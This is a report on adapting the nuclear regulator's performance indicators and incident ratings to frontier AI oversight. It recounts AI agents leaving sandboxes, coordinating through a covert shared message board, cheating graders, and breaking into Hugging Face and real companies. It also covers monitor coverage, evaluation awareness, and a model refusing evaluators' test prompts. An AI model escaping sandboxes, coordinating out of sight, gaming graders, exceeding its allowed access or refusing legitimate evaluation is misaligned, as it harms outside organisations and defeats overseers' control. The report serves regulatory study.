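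The other changes were smaller. In April, version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains, alongside its existing critical levels. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how its practices meet new legal requirements, and kept its existing framework as the foundation. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which replaced the version that the institute reviewed, covers loss of control as well as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

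OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous capability. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open unprecedented new ones. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from experts' assessments and several days of test results. A regulator could not have predicted the announcement from a published test score.

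Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows that a numerical threshold can still require judgment. One way to meet it is for AI to double the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Determining whether this has happened requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI's help. Anthropic may also count progress that it expects but has not yet observed.

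People looking at the same company's research therefore reached different conclusions. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

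According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic wrote days later in the documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, the company told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner says both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other about the company's overall progress. The threshold is therefore open to interpretation in a way that a plant's scram count is not.

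### Why a capability score is not a performance indicator

Most of the thresholds above concern what a model can do. Like the size of a reactor's core, a model's capabilities affect how much harm bad management could cause. The NRC's indicators, such as scrams, unreliable pumps and missed steps in emergency drills, instead measure how well a company manages its reactor. A larger core contains more radioactive material, but the NRC does not rate a plant White for having one.

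New York's restaurant rules depend on the same distinction. Potato salad is more hazardous than crackers, so the city requires restaurants to keep it cold. It penalizes a restaurant for letting potato salad get warm, but not for serving it.

If a regulator put capability scores into something like the Action Matrix, the responses would make little sense. After a White finding, the company must explain what went wrong, but a high capability score usually means the developer achieved what it intended. The Frontier Model Forum notes that the biological skills that help with drug discovery are closely related to those that help with weapons. A plant can return to Green by fixing the problem, but developers build each model to be more capable than the last, so every leading developer would soon be in the worst column and stay there, however careful it was.

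The invented figures from the cyberattack example show how misleading the ranking could be. Developer A's model scores 80%, and its safeguards let through 0.5% of criminal groups. Developer B's weaker model scores 60%, but its safeguards let through 6%.

| | Added chance of success per group | Share past the safeguards | Added yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 5 points | 0.5% | 20 × 0.5% × 5% = 0.5% |
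| Developer B | 2 points | 6% | 20 × 6% × 2% = 2.4% |

A ranking by capability would send the inspectors to Developer A. Developer B is the one that exceeds the 1% tolerance.

The capability score should determine which safeguards a developer needs, and the control indicators should determine how closely the regulator looks at the developer. KRI and KCI pairs already work this way. Some abilities may be too dangerous for any available safeguard. Schuett and colleagues call thresholds for these abilities "red lines", and a capability result alone would have to be enough to stop development when a model crosses one. The distinction between capability and control indicators is less clear for a model's tendencies, such as deceiving its users, because these are a hazard but also partly a result of how well the developer trained the model.

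### Seven candidate indicators

The first indicator in the table measures the hazard. The rest measure how well a developer manages it.

| Indicator | Unit | Who can measure it | Leads or lags harm | Response it could trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability score | Share of test tasks completed | The developer, or outside evaluators with full access to the model | Leads | Stricter thresholds for the control indicators |
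| Safeguard failure rate under test | Share of attacks that succeed, for a fixed amount of effort | Outside testers | Leads | Limits on who may use the model |
| Security incidents | Number per quarter, with the amount of activity searched | The developer, with spot checks of its logs | Lags, though small incidents can come before large ones | An inspection of the causes |
| Time from first signal to understanding | Days | An embedded evaluator using the developer's logs | Lags | A review of how staff handle unexplained events |
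| Overdue corrective actions | Number, and days past the deadline | The regulator or an embedded evaluator | Leads | Referral to a senior official, then a formal order |
| Share of internal AI activity monitored | Percentage of AI agents' actions | The developer, with samples checked by an embedded evaluator | Leads | Limits on what unmonitored agents may do |
| Time to build against time to check | Days, as two figures | An outside supervisor | Leads | A hold on the next training run or release |

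None of these indicators has an established normal value, and a developer could distort most of them. Each is also hard to define in its own way, even if the developer is honest.

Capability tests show more easily that a model can do something than that it cannot. Campos and colleagues therefore want tests that estimate the upper limit of a model's abilities, using as much effort as real attackers would. They propose repeating the tests as training uses more computing power, and at fixed intervals, because new tools and better instructions can make a finished model more capable.

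The failure rate of a safeguard depends on who is attacking it. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses, on the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. It also built an automated attack system and, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, achieved its goal of having the system find at least as much as all the bounty hunters together. Better testing is good for safety, but it finds more weaknesses in the same filter, so the developer will report a worse failure rate. A regulator could avoid penalizing developers for better testing by having the same outside team spend the same number of hours on every developer's safeguards.

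Incident counts have a similar weakness because they depend on how much the developer searches. After OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems, or about one per 35,000 transcripts. Before the search, these incidents would not have appeared in any count, and a company that never searched could still report zero. A regulator should therefore ask how much activity the developer searched as well as what it found.

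OpenAI's case also shows why the time from first signal to understanding is worth recording. Engineers saw some unauthorized traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest routinely measuring this interval, which was about two months in this case. But nobody can calculate it until the case is solved, because only then does anyone know which event was the first signal. A more useful figure for a regulator would be the number of events that have stayed unexplained for more than, say, 30 days, which would have been available in June, before the audit.

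Counting overdue corrective actions requires no risk model, as the 31 open findings at Silicon Valley Bank showed. The count depends on who sets the deadlines, though, because a company that can extend its own deadlines will seldom be overdue. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations at least every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that its latest round had been three days late and, according to its log of policy versions, extended the interval to six months. The stated reason was to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing (Anthropic, 2026). The delay was trivial and the reason is plausible, but the company was able to double its own deadline.

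Developers increasingly use AI agents to build new models, which makes monitoring those agents more important. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents' actions, and how they divide their computing power, and it includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. The company also aims to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems.

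The share of activity monitored is of little use without the share of problems that the monitor catches. Suppose one developer monitors 98% of its agents' actions with a system that catches 70% of planted problems, while another monitors 80% with a system that catches 90%. The first would detect about 69% of problems and the second 72%, so the second has slightly better oversight despite much lower coverage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers how the company monitors internal use and evaluates that monitoring, so at least one developer already has the material for a combined figure.

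### Time to build against time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish two durations for every new generation of models. Time to build runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Time to check is how long an independent team with full access needs to complete a predefined review of what the model can now do, where it should not be trusted, and what remains unexplained.

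Suppose a developer begins training each model as soon as the previous one is ready. If building takes 150 days and checking takes 60, the review of one model ends 90 days before its successor is ready. If building takes 60 days and checking takes 90, the successor is ready 30 days before the review ends, and a single review team falls another 30 days behind with each generation.

Rosenbacke and colleagues treat review taking longer than training as a warning that a developer may be accumulating "review debt", meaning that it trains or releases new models before anyone has properly assessed the problems found in earlier ones. They reject using this as an automatic trigger because a careful review may reasonably take longer than training and a quick one may be excellent, so neither the gap nor the ratio between the two times measures safety.

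The actual trigger would be a completion rule, which the developer publishes before a new generation begins. The rule lists what the developer must finish before the next major step, such as particular evaluations, a review of any serious incidents, and a decision to resolve or explicitly accept each known uncertainty. A developer could publish the rule and both durations without anyone's permission. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose making the rule binding later, by contract.

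Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to manipulate both clocks as soon as the clocks matter. A developer could start the building clock late, or define the review so narrowly that it always finishes on time. An outside supervisor would therefore keep the clocks, record the building time in stages, audit a sample of decisions and publish any exception to the rule. They also concede that such a rule moves discretion to the people who define the trigger, measure it and verify that someone has met it, rather than removing discretion altogether.

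In November 2026, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, which he heads, had postponed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. A fixed wait is easy to verify and gives reviewers time they might not otherwise get, but on its own it doesn't ensure that they finish. To ensure that the research starts only after the necessary checks are done, Anthropic would have to list those checks and let someone outside the company confirm that they were completed.

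## Setting baselines with a handful of companies and short-lived models

A developer that reports 12 overdue corrective actions might be careless or typical. Before a regulator can tie a response to that number, it has to know what to expect from a company that is running normally. When the NRC worked this out for its indicators in the late 1990s, it had about 100 reactors to compare.

### How the NRC chose its thresholds

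For the White thresholds, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, gave NRC staff charts of the highest value each plant had recorded for each indicator. The staff picked a round number that about 95% of plants had stayed within. They also considered using the average plus two standard deviations (a measure of spread), but a few very poor performers could have raised that limit and made it too lenient. The 95% rule avoids this problem because it ignores how far a plant exceeds the limit.

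The NRC used probabilistic risk assessments to set the Yellow and Red thresholds for indicators such as scrams. According to its *Reactor oversight process basis document* (2024), the staff changed the input that matched the indicator until the core damage frequency had risen by 1 in 100,000 per year, and used that input value as the Yellow threshold. The value that added 1 in 10,000 per year became the Red threshold. The staff had results from 25 models. For some indicators, even large changes in the input barely affected the calculated risk, so the staff had to find another basis for the thresholds.

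The NRC had no numerical definition of unacceptable risk, so choosing the two risk figures was a matter of judgment. The staff took the figures from guidance on permanent changes to a plant's license, reasoning that an uncorrected weakness amounts to a permanent change.

The staff used rougher methods where data were thin. For emergency drills, they reviewed inspection reports from 1994 to 1997 and counted a decision as correct if inspectors had recorded no problem with it. They found 51 failures in about 1,410 decisions, a success rate of 96%. They subtracted a margin for natural variation, which they admitted was not rigorous, and rounded the resulting 87% up to 90%. They had no usable data on the share of emergency staff who take part in drills, so experts from the NRC and the industry agreed on 80%, which some inspectors considered too lenient to be meaningful.

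The NRC then tried the whole process at eight sites for six months in 1999. Plants submitted more historical data in January 2000. In March, weeks before the official start, the NRC had to correct several thresholds, even though it had years of records from 100 similar plants. It lowered the White threshold for unplanned power changes from 8 to 6, for example, and raised the one for safety system failures at one type of reactor from 5 to 6.

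### Twenty reports a year

Suppose that five frontier AI developers each report an indicator every quarter, and that a high value is bad. After a year the regulator has 20 values. Like the NRC, it wants to find the level that 95% of normal reports stay below, known as the 95th percentile. With so few values, the obvious choice is the highest one so far. But each normal report has a 95% chance of falling below the true 95th percentile, so:

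chance that all 20 reports fall below it = 0.95^20 ≈ 36%

If the highest of the 20 values falls below the 95th percentile, the regulator's limit is too strict, and more than 5% of normal reports will trigger a response. The limit could also be much too loose. There is an 18% chance that the highest value lies above the 99th percentile, and a developer could then get considerably worse before anyone noticed. For 100 reactors with one value each, the chance that the highest falls below the 95th percentile is only about 0.6%.

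The regulator needs 59 reports to be 95% confident that at least one exceeds the 95th percentile, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. Five developers would take three years to produce that many. Waiting for them would protect developers from a limit that is too strict, but the limit could still be too loose to protect the public. The highest of 59 values has a 45% chance of being above the 99th percentile, so the regulator would probably do better to use the second or third highest.

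These calculations assume that every report is an independent draw from the same unchanging range of values, which makes the result look better than it is. A developer's report in June will resemble its report in March, because it has the same staff, the same safeguards and sometimes the same model. In the extreme case, where each developer's four reports are identical, 20 reports provide only as much information as five. The chance that all of them fall below the 95th percentile rises to 77%, and collecting 59 independent reports takes 12 years.

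Incidents at different developers can also have the same cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that four cases of unauthorized access arose from evaluations that one outside partner had built and misconfigured. If a partner made the same mistake for several developers, their incident counts would all rise in the same quarter, and the regulator might mistake a single error for an industry norm.

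### A real series from one company

Anthropic tests how its models behave in a deliberately weakened sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the share of scenarios in which each model used login credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 9 | 39% |
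| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 22 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 9 | 3.1% |

"Normal" is hard to define here because the average, 15%, is far from all three results. For unplanned power changes, the NRC set the White threshold at the industry average plus one standard deviation. The same rule would put the threshold here at about 36%, so a model that scored ten times as high as Mythos 5.2 would still be Green. If the regulator left out Mythos 5 as an outlier, the threshold would be 3.3%, and a developer whose model scored 3.4% would be rated White. With 1,000 test scenarios, chance alone would typically move the result by about half a percentage point.

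The threshold therefore depends almost entirely on whether Mythos 5 belongs in the normal range, and three numbers are too few to decide that. One reason to leave it out is that Anthropic's next models did much better. But Mythos 5 was a real product of a leading developer, and a future model could behave the same way.

The rate also depends on what the test counts. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test of this kind that Anthropic now runs on new models before deployment. In its deliberately tempting scenarios, recent Claude models reach outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but go on to misbehave far less often than earlier models did. A regulator that counted every time a model reached outside would get a very different baseline from one that counted only the misbehavior that followed. Simple measures that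 a company can apply at deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules, cut reaching outside by up to 96%. At that maximum, a rate of 30% would fall to about 1%, so the regulator would have to specify whether the test is run with those measures in place.

A different test gave a different rate for the same model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). With only 43 runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 35%. Models that recognize a test may also behave differently, and cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company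 has hardly estimated the size of this effect.

### Tests and models that wear out

Between June 9 and November 9, Anthropic released the three models in the table and Mythos 5.1, which came out on September 1. Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). On the nuclear plants' reporting schedule, a regulator would have received the first figures on Opus 5.5 around October 21, and Anthropic released a more capable model 19 days later. At this pace, Anthropic would release about 20 more models in the three years that five developers need to produce 60 quarterly reports.

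The tests become outdated almost as quickly as the models. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, and METR could not establish a limit without developing more hard tasks. Anthropic tests whether models can rediscover 1,829 publicly known software vulnerabilities. Pogorelec reports that Opus 5.5 found 81.3% of them with its safeguards disabled, and that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% seven weeks later. Another gain of the same size would bring the score to 98%, leaving the test almost no room to measure further improvement.

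Thresholds are also harder to set when scores climb a little with each release. In one of Anthropic's biology exercises, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that the newer model does not cross its next biological threshold, but objects that the company has not explained what higher number would cross it. If no model scores much higher than the one before it, a baseline drawn from recent models will rise with them and never trigger a response.

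### Managing without a settled baseline

A regulator could measure the company instead of the model. Developers replace their models every few months, but their staff, logs and habits of dealing with known problems carry over, so their reports stay comparable for longer. These measurements are less informative about the danger of any particular model, since a company with no overdue corrective actions can still release a hazardous one. They are also hard to define consistently. The NRC considered an indicator for emergency-preparedness corrections completed on time, but rejected it because plants documented their corrections differently and had no common standard for "on time".

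A single company's incident count can also be too small to interpret. A developer that averages one serious incident per quarter would, by chance alone, have none in 37% of quarters and three or more in 8%. Dividing by the amount of activity helps only if everybody counts activity the same way. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, or one per 47,000. It later scanned 481 million, including many with no connection to cybersecurity, and found the same three plus a fourth from a set that the first search had missed. The rate fell to one per 120 million because the second scan covered far more transcripts.

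The NRC handled a similar shortage of data by combining indicators. It had planned separate ones for classifying an emergency, notifying the authorities and recommending protective measures, but a typical plant would have only about 60 chances a year to do any of these, including as few as five to recommend protective measures. The combined indicator is steadier, but the regulator cannot tell from it which of the three skills is getting worse.

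Another approach is to compare each developer with its own past, which avoids treating five very different companies as one population. But this favors developers that start with high rates. If a developer turned White whenever its rate rose to one and a half times last year's, one that began at 39% could climb to 58% and stay Green, while one that began at 3.1% would turn White at 5%. Companies would therefore have a reason to report a poor first year. One developer would also take almost 15 years to produce 59 quarterly reports, and its history might be a poor guide to its next model. One limitation Anthropic lists in its August risk report is that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

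The regulator could establish a baseline fastest by running the same set of tests on every model. If each of the five developers kept six earlier models available, the regulator could have 30 results within months instead of waiting a year and a half for quarterly reports. Models from the same developer resemble each other, so those 30 results would provide less information than 30 independent ones, but they would all come from the same tests.

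The main difficulty is getting access to the models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards, because it refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. A regulator could demand a version without those safeguards, but it would also need a very secure place to run it, because the model affected real organizations when the UK institute tested such a version. Once models reach the top of the scale, the regulator has to write harder tests. It could run the old and new tests on the same models to link the two sets of results, at roughly twice the expense.

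Limits derived from a risk target need no baseline. In the invented example of criminal groups using a model for cyberattacks, a 1% yearly risk tolerance meant that safeguards could let through at most 2.5% of groups, whatever other developers achieved. A regulator can also check a 2.5% limit with few observations. If a safeguard's true failure rate were 2.5%, the chance of no failures in 119 independent attempts would be just under 5%, so such a run would be good evidence that the rate is lower. For a limit of 0.01%, the regulator would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure. Real use can supply that many observations. For example, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored inside the company.

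An absolute limit is only as good as the risk model behind it. The NRC could turn its risk figures into a number of scrams because it had 25 sets of results from plant models. An AI regulator would have expert estimates that could easily be wrong by a factor of five. The regulator could follow the NRC and set levels a factor of ten apart, so that a moderate error would usually move a developer by no more than one level.

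Thresholds could also expire, for instance after a year, unless the regulator justified them again with newer data. The NRC replaces its indicators slowly. Plants used to report how reliably their warning sirens worked, until government alerts through other channels began to make the sirens obsolete. NRC staff recommended a replacement indicator in 2023, and it took effect in January 2025, a delay longer than most AI tests remain useful. An expiry date would make the regulator review thresholds sooner, but companies would lose some of the predictability that makes published thresholds attractive, and they could lobby for looser ones at each renewal. The old threshold should stay in force until a new one replaces it, so that a missed deadline doesn't abolish the limit.

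How precise a threshold must be depends on what happens when a developer crosses it. NRC staff accepted an approximate method for the Yellow thresholds partly because they regarded an indicator as a sign of performance, not a criterion for regulatory action. An AI regulator could reasonably send inspectors when a developer crosses a provisional threshold based on 20 reports. To stop a training run or a release, it would need an absolute limit that it could defend without knowing which indicator values are normal.

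## Rating the seriousness of an AI incident: the OpenAI and Hugging Face case

Quarterly figures are a poor guide to a single serious event, even with good baselines, so the NRC separately rates the mistakes behind such events. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had left their test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An AI regulator would have needed a way to rate this event.

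### From a note in May to a break-in in July

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was training and testing several research models that it did not plan to release, and one of them was responsible for most of what followed. Many of the agents had no internet access and no approved way to contact each other. On May 12, one agent left a note for others in a software service that the sandboxes shared. Agents that found such notes began to leave their own, and the service became a message board. Two weeks later, an agent reached the internet.

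| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet | A team noticed forbidden internet access and message board activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what it meant |
| June 26 | Gained administrator access to the shared service | Staff on call looked into an alert the next day and let the test continue |
| July 4 | Overloaded the service until it stopped working | Rebuilt it by July 8, which also erased the message board, and resumed testing |
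| July 8 | Reached the internet again and set up a new board | No response |
| July 10 to 12 | Broke into Hugging Face | No response |
| July 13 to 19 | Broke into OpenAI's own research systems | Received an alert on July 19 and began stopping the tests |

The June alert is the most awkward entry. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced the suspicious activity to agents using the message board to move through the network, and decided that the test did not need to stop. That was 13 days before the agents found the Hugging Face credentials they used.

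The agents were working on a very hard hacking exercise with 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the break-in, 93% were among those 198. Agents that got stuck looked for solutions outside. Most of them already had the correct answer by cheating, but believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. It did not, so breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores. Some agents recognized the activity as wrong and refused to take part.

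The intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company found no sign that they had altered its public models or software. Its monitoring detected the intrusion, and it published its account on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI received its own alert three days later.

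In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people can keep control of more capable agents. The panel, 40 experts convened by the UN General Assembly, saw an immediate lesson about lapses in basic security. It was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. In the summary of its brief on the case, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel gives no estimate of how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. The NRC's method of rating a finding requires that kind of estimate.

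### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By the next day, it had found the three incidents described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each one, the outside partner's misconfigured exercise had a fictional target but was connected to the real internet, although Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access.

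Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It continued after recognizing that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published malware that 15 real systems installed in about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

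Anthropic changed its mind about the cause of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that claim about the models' beliefs in its later assessment. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record and given it stronger evidence that the internet was real, and its behavior hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

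Anthropic also rated each model's conduct on a scale from red to green, and it describes the ratings as subjective. Mythos 5 received two reds and an orange, and Opus 4.7 received a green and two yellows. These ratings apply to the model, whereas the NRC uses colors to rate a company's mistake by the danger it created.

### What the NRC's method would need

An NRC inspector would start by identifying the mistake. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the company must have failed to meet a requirement or standard and been reasonably able to foresee and correct the cause. A dangerous condition that no mistake caused, like the pump that fails by chance, gets no color, though the NRC can deal with it in other ways.

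Some of what went wrong at OpenAI might go unrated on these grounds. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in a sandbox that OpenAI had tested. Other failures were easier to foresee. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of most coding agents its staff used and of many models in training, but not of the agents in this exercise. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It also ran the models with weaker safeguards than its customers' versions have, to see what the models could do. Nobody stopped the tests after the warnings in May and June.

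The inspector would still need a standard to compare this conduct with. OpenAI has since adopted one, which requires reasoning monitors whenever models of about this strength or higher use tools in training or testing. A regulator that wanted to rate such failures consistently would have to write its own standard.

The rating would not depend on whether anyone was hurt. When the cooling of one shut-down reactor failed, the operators restored it well before the water could boil. The NRC told the company that the event had caused no actual safety consequence, and proposed a rating above Green anyway. What counts is how likely the event was to end in disaster. For an AI incident, the calculation would be:

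added yearly risk = incidents of this kind per year × chance that one of them ends in disaster

There is some evidence for the first number. Six incidents came to light in 2026: the one at OpenAI, Anthropic's four, and one in which the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5. All six ended without a disaster, but this is very little evidence about the second number. Even if each incident had a 39% chance of ending in disaster, six in a row would end harmlessly about 5% of the time (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05). To show with the same confidence that the chance was below 1 in 100,000, a regulator would need about 300,000 harmless incidents.

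If a company has one such incident a year and the regulator borrows the NRC's bands for core damage, the incident would be rated Green at a 1 in 2 million chance of ending in disaster, White at 1 in 200,000, Yellow at 1 in 20,000 and Red at 1 in 2,000. I could not justify choosing one of these probabilities over the next, and neither could any expert.

 

The NRC's estimates are uncertain too. The backup pump was rated White on an estimate of 7.4 in a million, but the correct rating would be Green if that estimate were ten times too high and Yellow if it were ten times too low. For the AI incident, the plausible range of estimates covers all four colors.

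### Attempts to calculate the risk

Researchers have begun to build risk models for AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, whereas a reactor analyst would start from pipes and pumps. Assessors trace paths from each of these to harm in society and record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate. They place likelihood and severity in bands instead of giving single figures. The method makes judgments easier to check, but it cannot supply unrecorded failure rates.

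Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) came closer to a reactor-style calculation in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack and divided each attack into steps. For each model, they used an AI system's scores on hacking tests to estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Some estimates came from human experts and others from language models acting as experts. A computer simulation combined the uncertain estimates into a range of possible results.

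Such ranges widen quickly. Suppose that a result is the product of four estimates, each of which could be three times too high or too low:

- if all four errors point the same way, the result is off by a factor of 3^4 = 81
- if the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the typical combined error is about 3^√4 = 9

An error by a factor of nine shifts a rating by almost one color on the NRC's scale, and an error by a factor of 81 shifts it by almost two. The actual error probably lies between the two, because experts who are too pessimistic about one step tend to be too pessimistic about the next. These models also describe criminals who misuse AI. The OpenAI case involved no criminals, so an analyst would have to estimate how often agents leave their task on their own.

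The companies' experiments after the incidents provide some of those figures. When Anthropic restarted its research model from earlier points in the record, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. In a recreated exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around the customer version of ChatGPT can cut the rate at which a model breaks into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

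An analyst could put numbers like these into an event tree. For illustration, suppose a model tries to break out in 30% of runs, safeguards cut this by a factor of 100, and a monitor misses 10% of the remaining attempts. Then 30% × 1/100 × 10% = 0.03%, so three runs in 10,000 would end in an unnoticed breakout. Anthropic warns that such experiments are simulations and their results may not carry over to the real world.

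The experiments are more useful for comparisons. On the NRC's scale, a hundredfold difference in risk changes the rating by two colors, whatever the absolute risk. By that measure, running the tests without the customer safeguards could by itself have moved OpenAI's incident from Green to Yellow, or from White to Red.

No experiment covers the last branch of the tree, from a break-in to a disaster. An AI regulator could rate incidents by an intermediate outcome, just as the NRC mostly rates findings by core damage instead of deaths. The outcome could be, for example, agents operating outside a company for a day while nobody at the company can stop them. That would be close to the UN panel's definition of loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

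### How the NRC rates what it cannot calculate

A probabilistic risk assessment cannot show how much danger a faulty emergency plan adds, because the plan does not make an accident any less likely. A plant uses its emergency plan only after an accident has happened, so in its 2012 guidance the NRC set the probability of an accident at 1 and looked only at what the company would fail to do.

The NRC (2015) identified four parts of an emergency plan as the most significant for risk: classifying the emergency, notifying the authorities, assessing the situation and protecting people. One version of the guidance gave the loss of one of these functions as an example of a Yellow finding, and the loss of a less important function as an example of a White finding. The version issued in May (NRC, 2026) still uses qualitative analysis and flowcharts to rate emergency preparedness.

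For radiation that could reach the public, the NRC (2021) uses a set of connected diagrams, and the inspector follows every branch that applies. For security findings, the NRC tells inspectors in draft guidance not to combine several mistakes into one more serious finding. If a finding includes several examples, the most serious one determines its color.

*Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria* describes the NRC's general method for cases that its risk models handle badly. An NRC draft would have allowed the method when a PRA could not give a reasonable estimate within 90 days. Under *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria*, officials may not switch to this method on the grounds that another method's color looks too high or too low. They must keep the color and ask to depart from the Action Matrix instead. Without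 this rule, a company or an impatient manager could look for the method that gives the most convenient answer.

These ratings share a scale with the calculated ones because the NRC defines each color in words as well as numbers. The NRC describes a White finding as having low to moderate significance, a Yellow one substantial and a Red one high. Even for reactor equipment, inspectors sometimes only need to check which safeguards still work. Morgan Lewis reports that, under the screening rules that took effect in May 2026, a faulty valve in the containment, the sealed structure around a reactor, is Green if another valve on the same line works and the path is otherwise sound.

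### A chart for AI incidents

An AI regulator could borrow from both the emergency and the valve rules. It would assume that a capable model tries to get out, then count the barriers that stood in its way. The sketch below illustrates this with six barriers, and its entries rest on the companies' own accounts.

| Barrier | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox keeps the model away from outside systems | Failed | Failed |
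| Safeguards block harmful actions | Reduced for the test | Off for the test |
| Monitoring warns the company in time | Failed during the break-in | Failed |
| Staff stop the agents after a warning | Failed in June | Held |
| The model's weights stay on the company's servers | Held | Held |
| The company can shut the agents down | Held | Held |
| Barriers left | 2 | 3 |

The entry on weights is important because OpenAI could not have ended the incident by stopping its own tests if its agents had moved themselves off the company's computers. *On the Loose* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) points out that the agents never did so.

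The table leaves out the victims' defenses because a developer should not get a better rating for happening to attack an organization with good security. Hugging Face caught the intruders, but two of the organizations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing.

The second input is time. The NRC counts every day a pump is out of order, whether or not anyone knows about it, and the chart would likewise include all the time the gap in the sandbox was open.

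| Barriers left | Gap open for less than a day | One to seven days | More than a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | Green | Green | White |
| 3 | Green | White | White |
| 2 | White | Yellow | Yellow |
| 0 or 1 | Yellow | Red | Red |

OpenAI's agents first reached the internet on May 26, and the company began stopping the tests 54 days later, on July 19. Even counting only from July 8, when OpenAI rebuilt the shared service, the gap was open for 11 days. With two barriers left, the incident is Yellow. Anthropic's exercises were misconfigured at various times between January and July, so its incidents are White.

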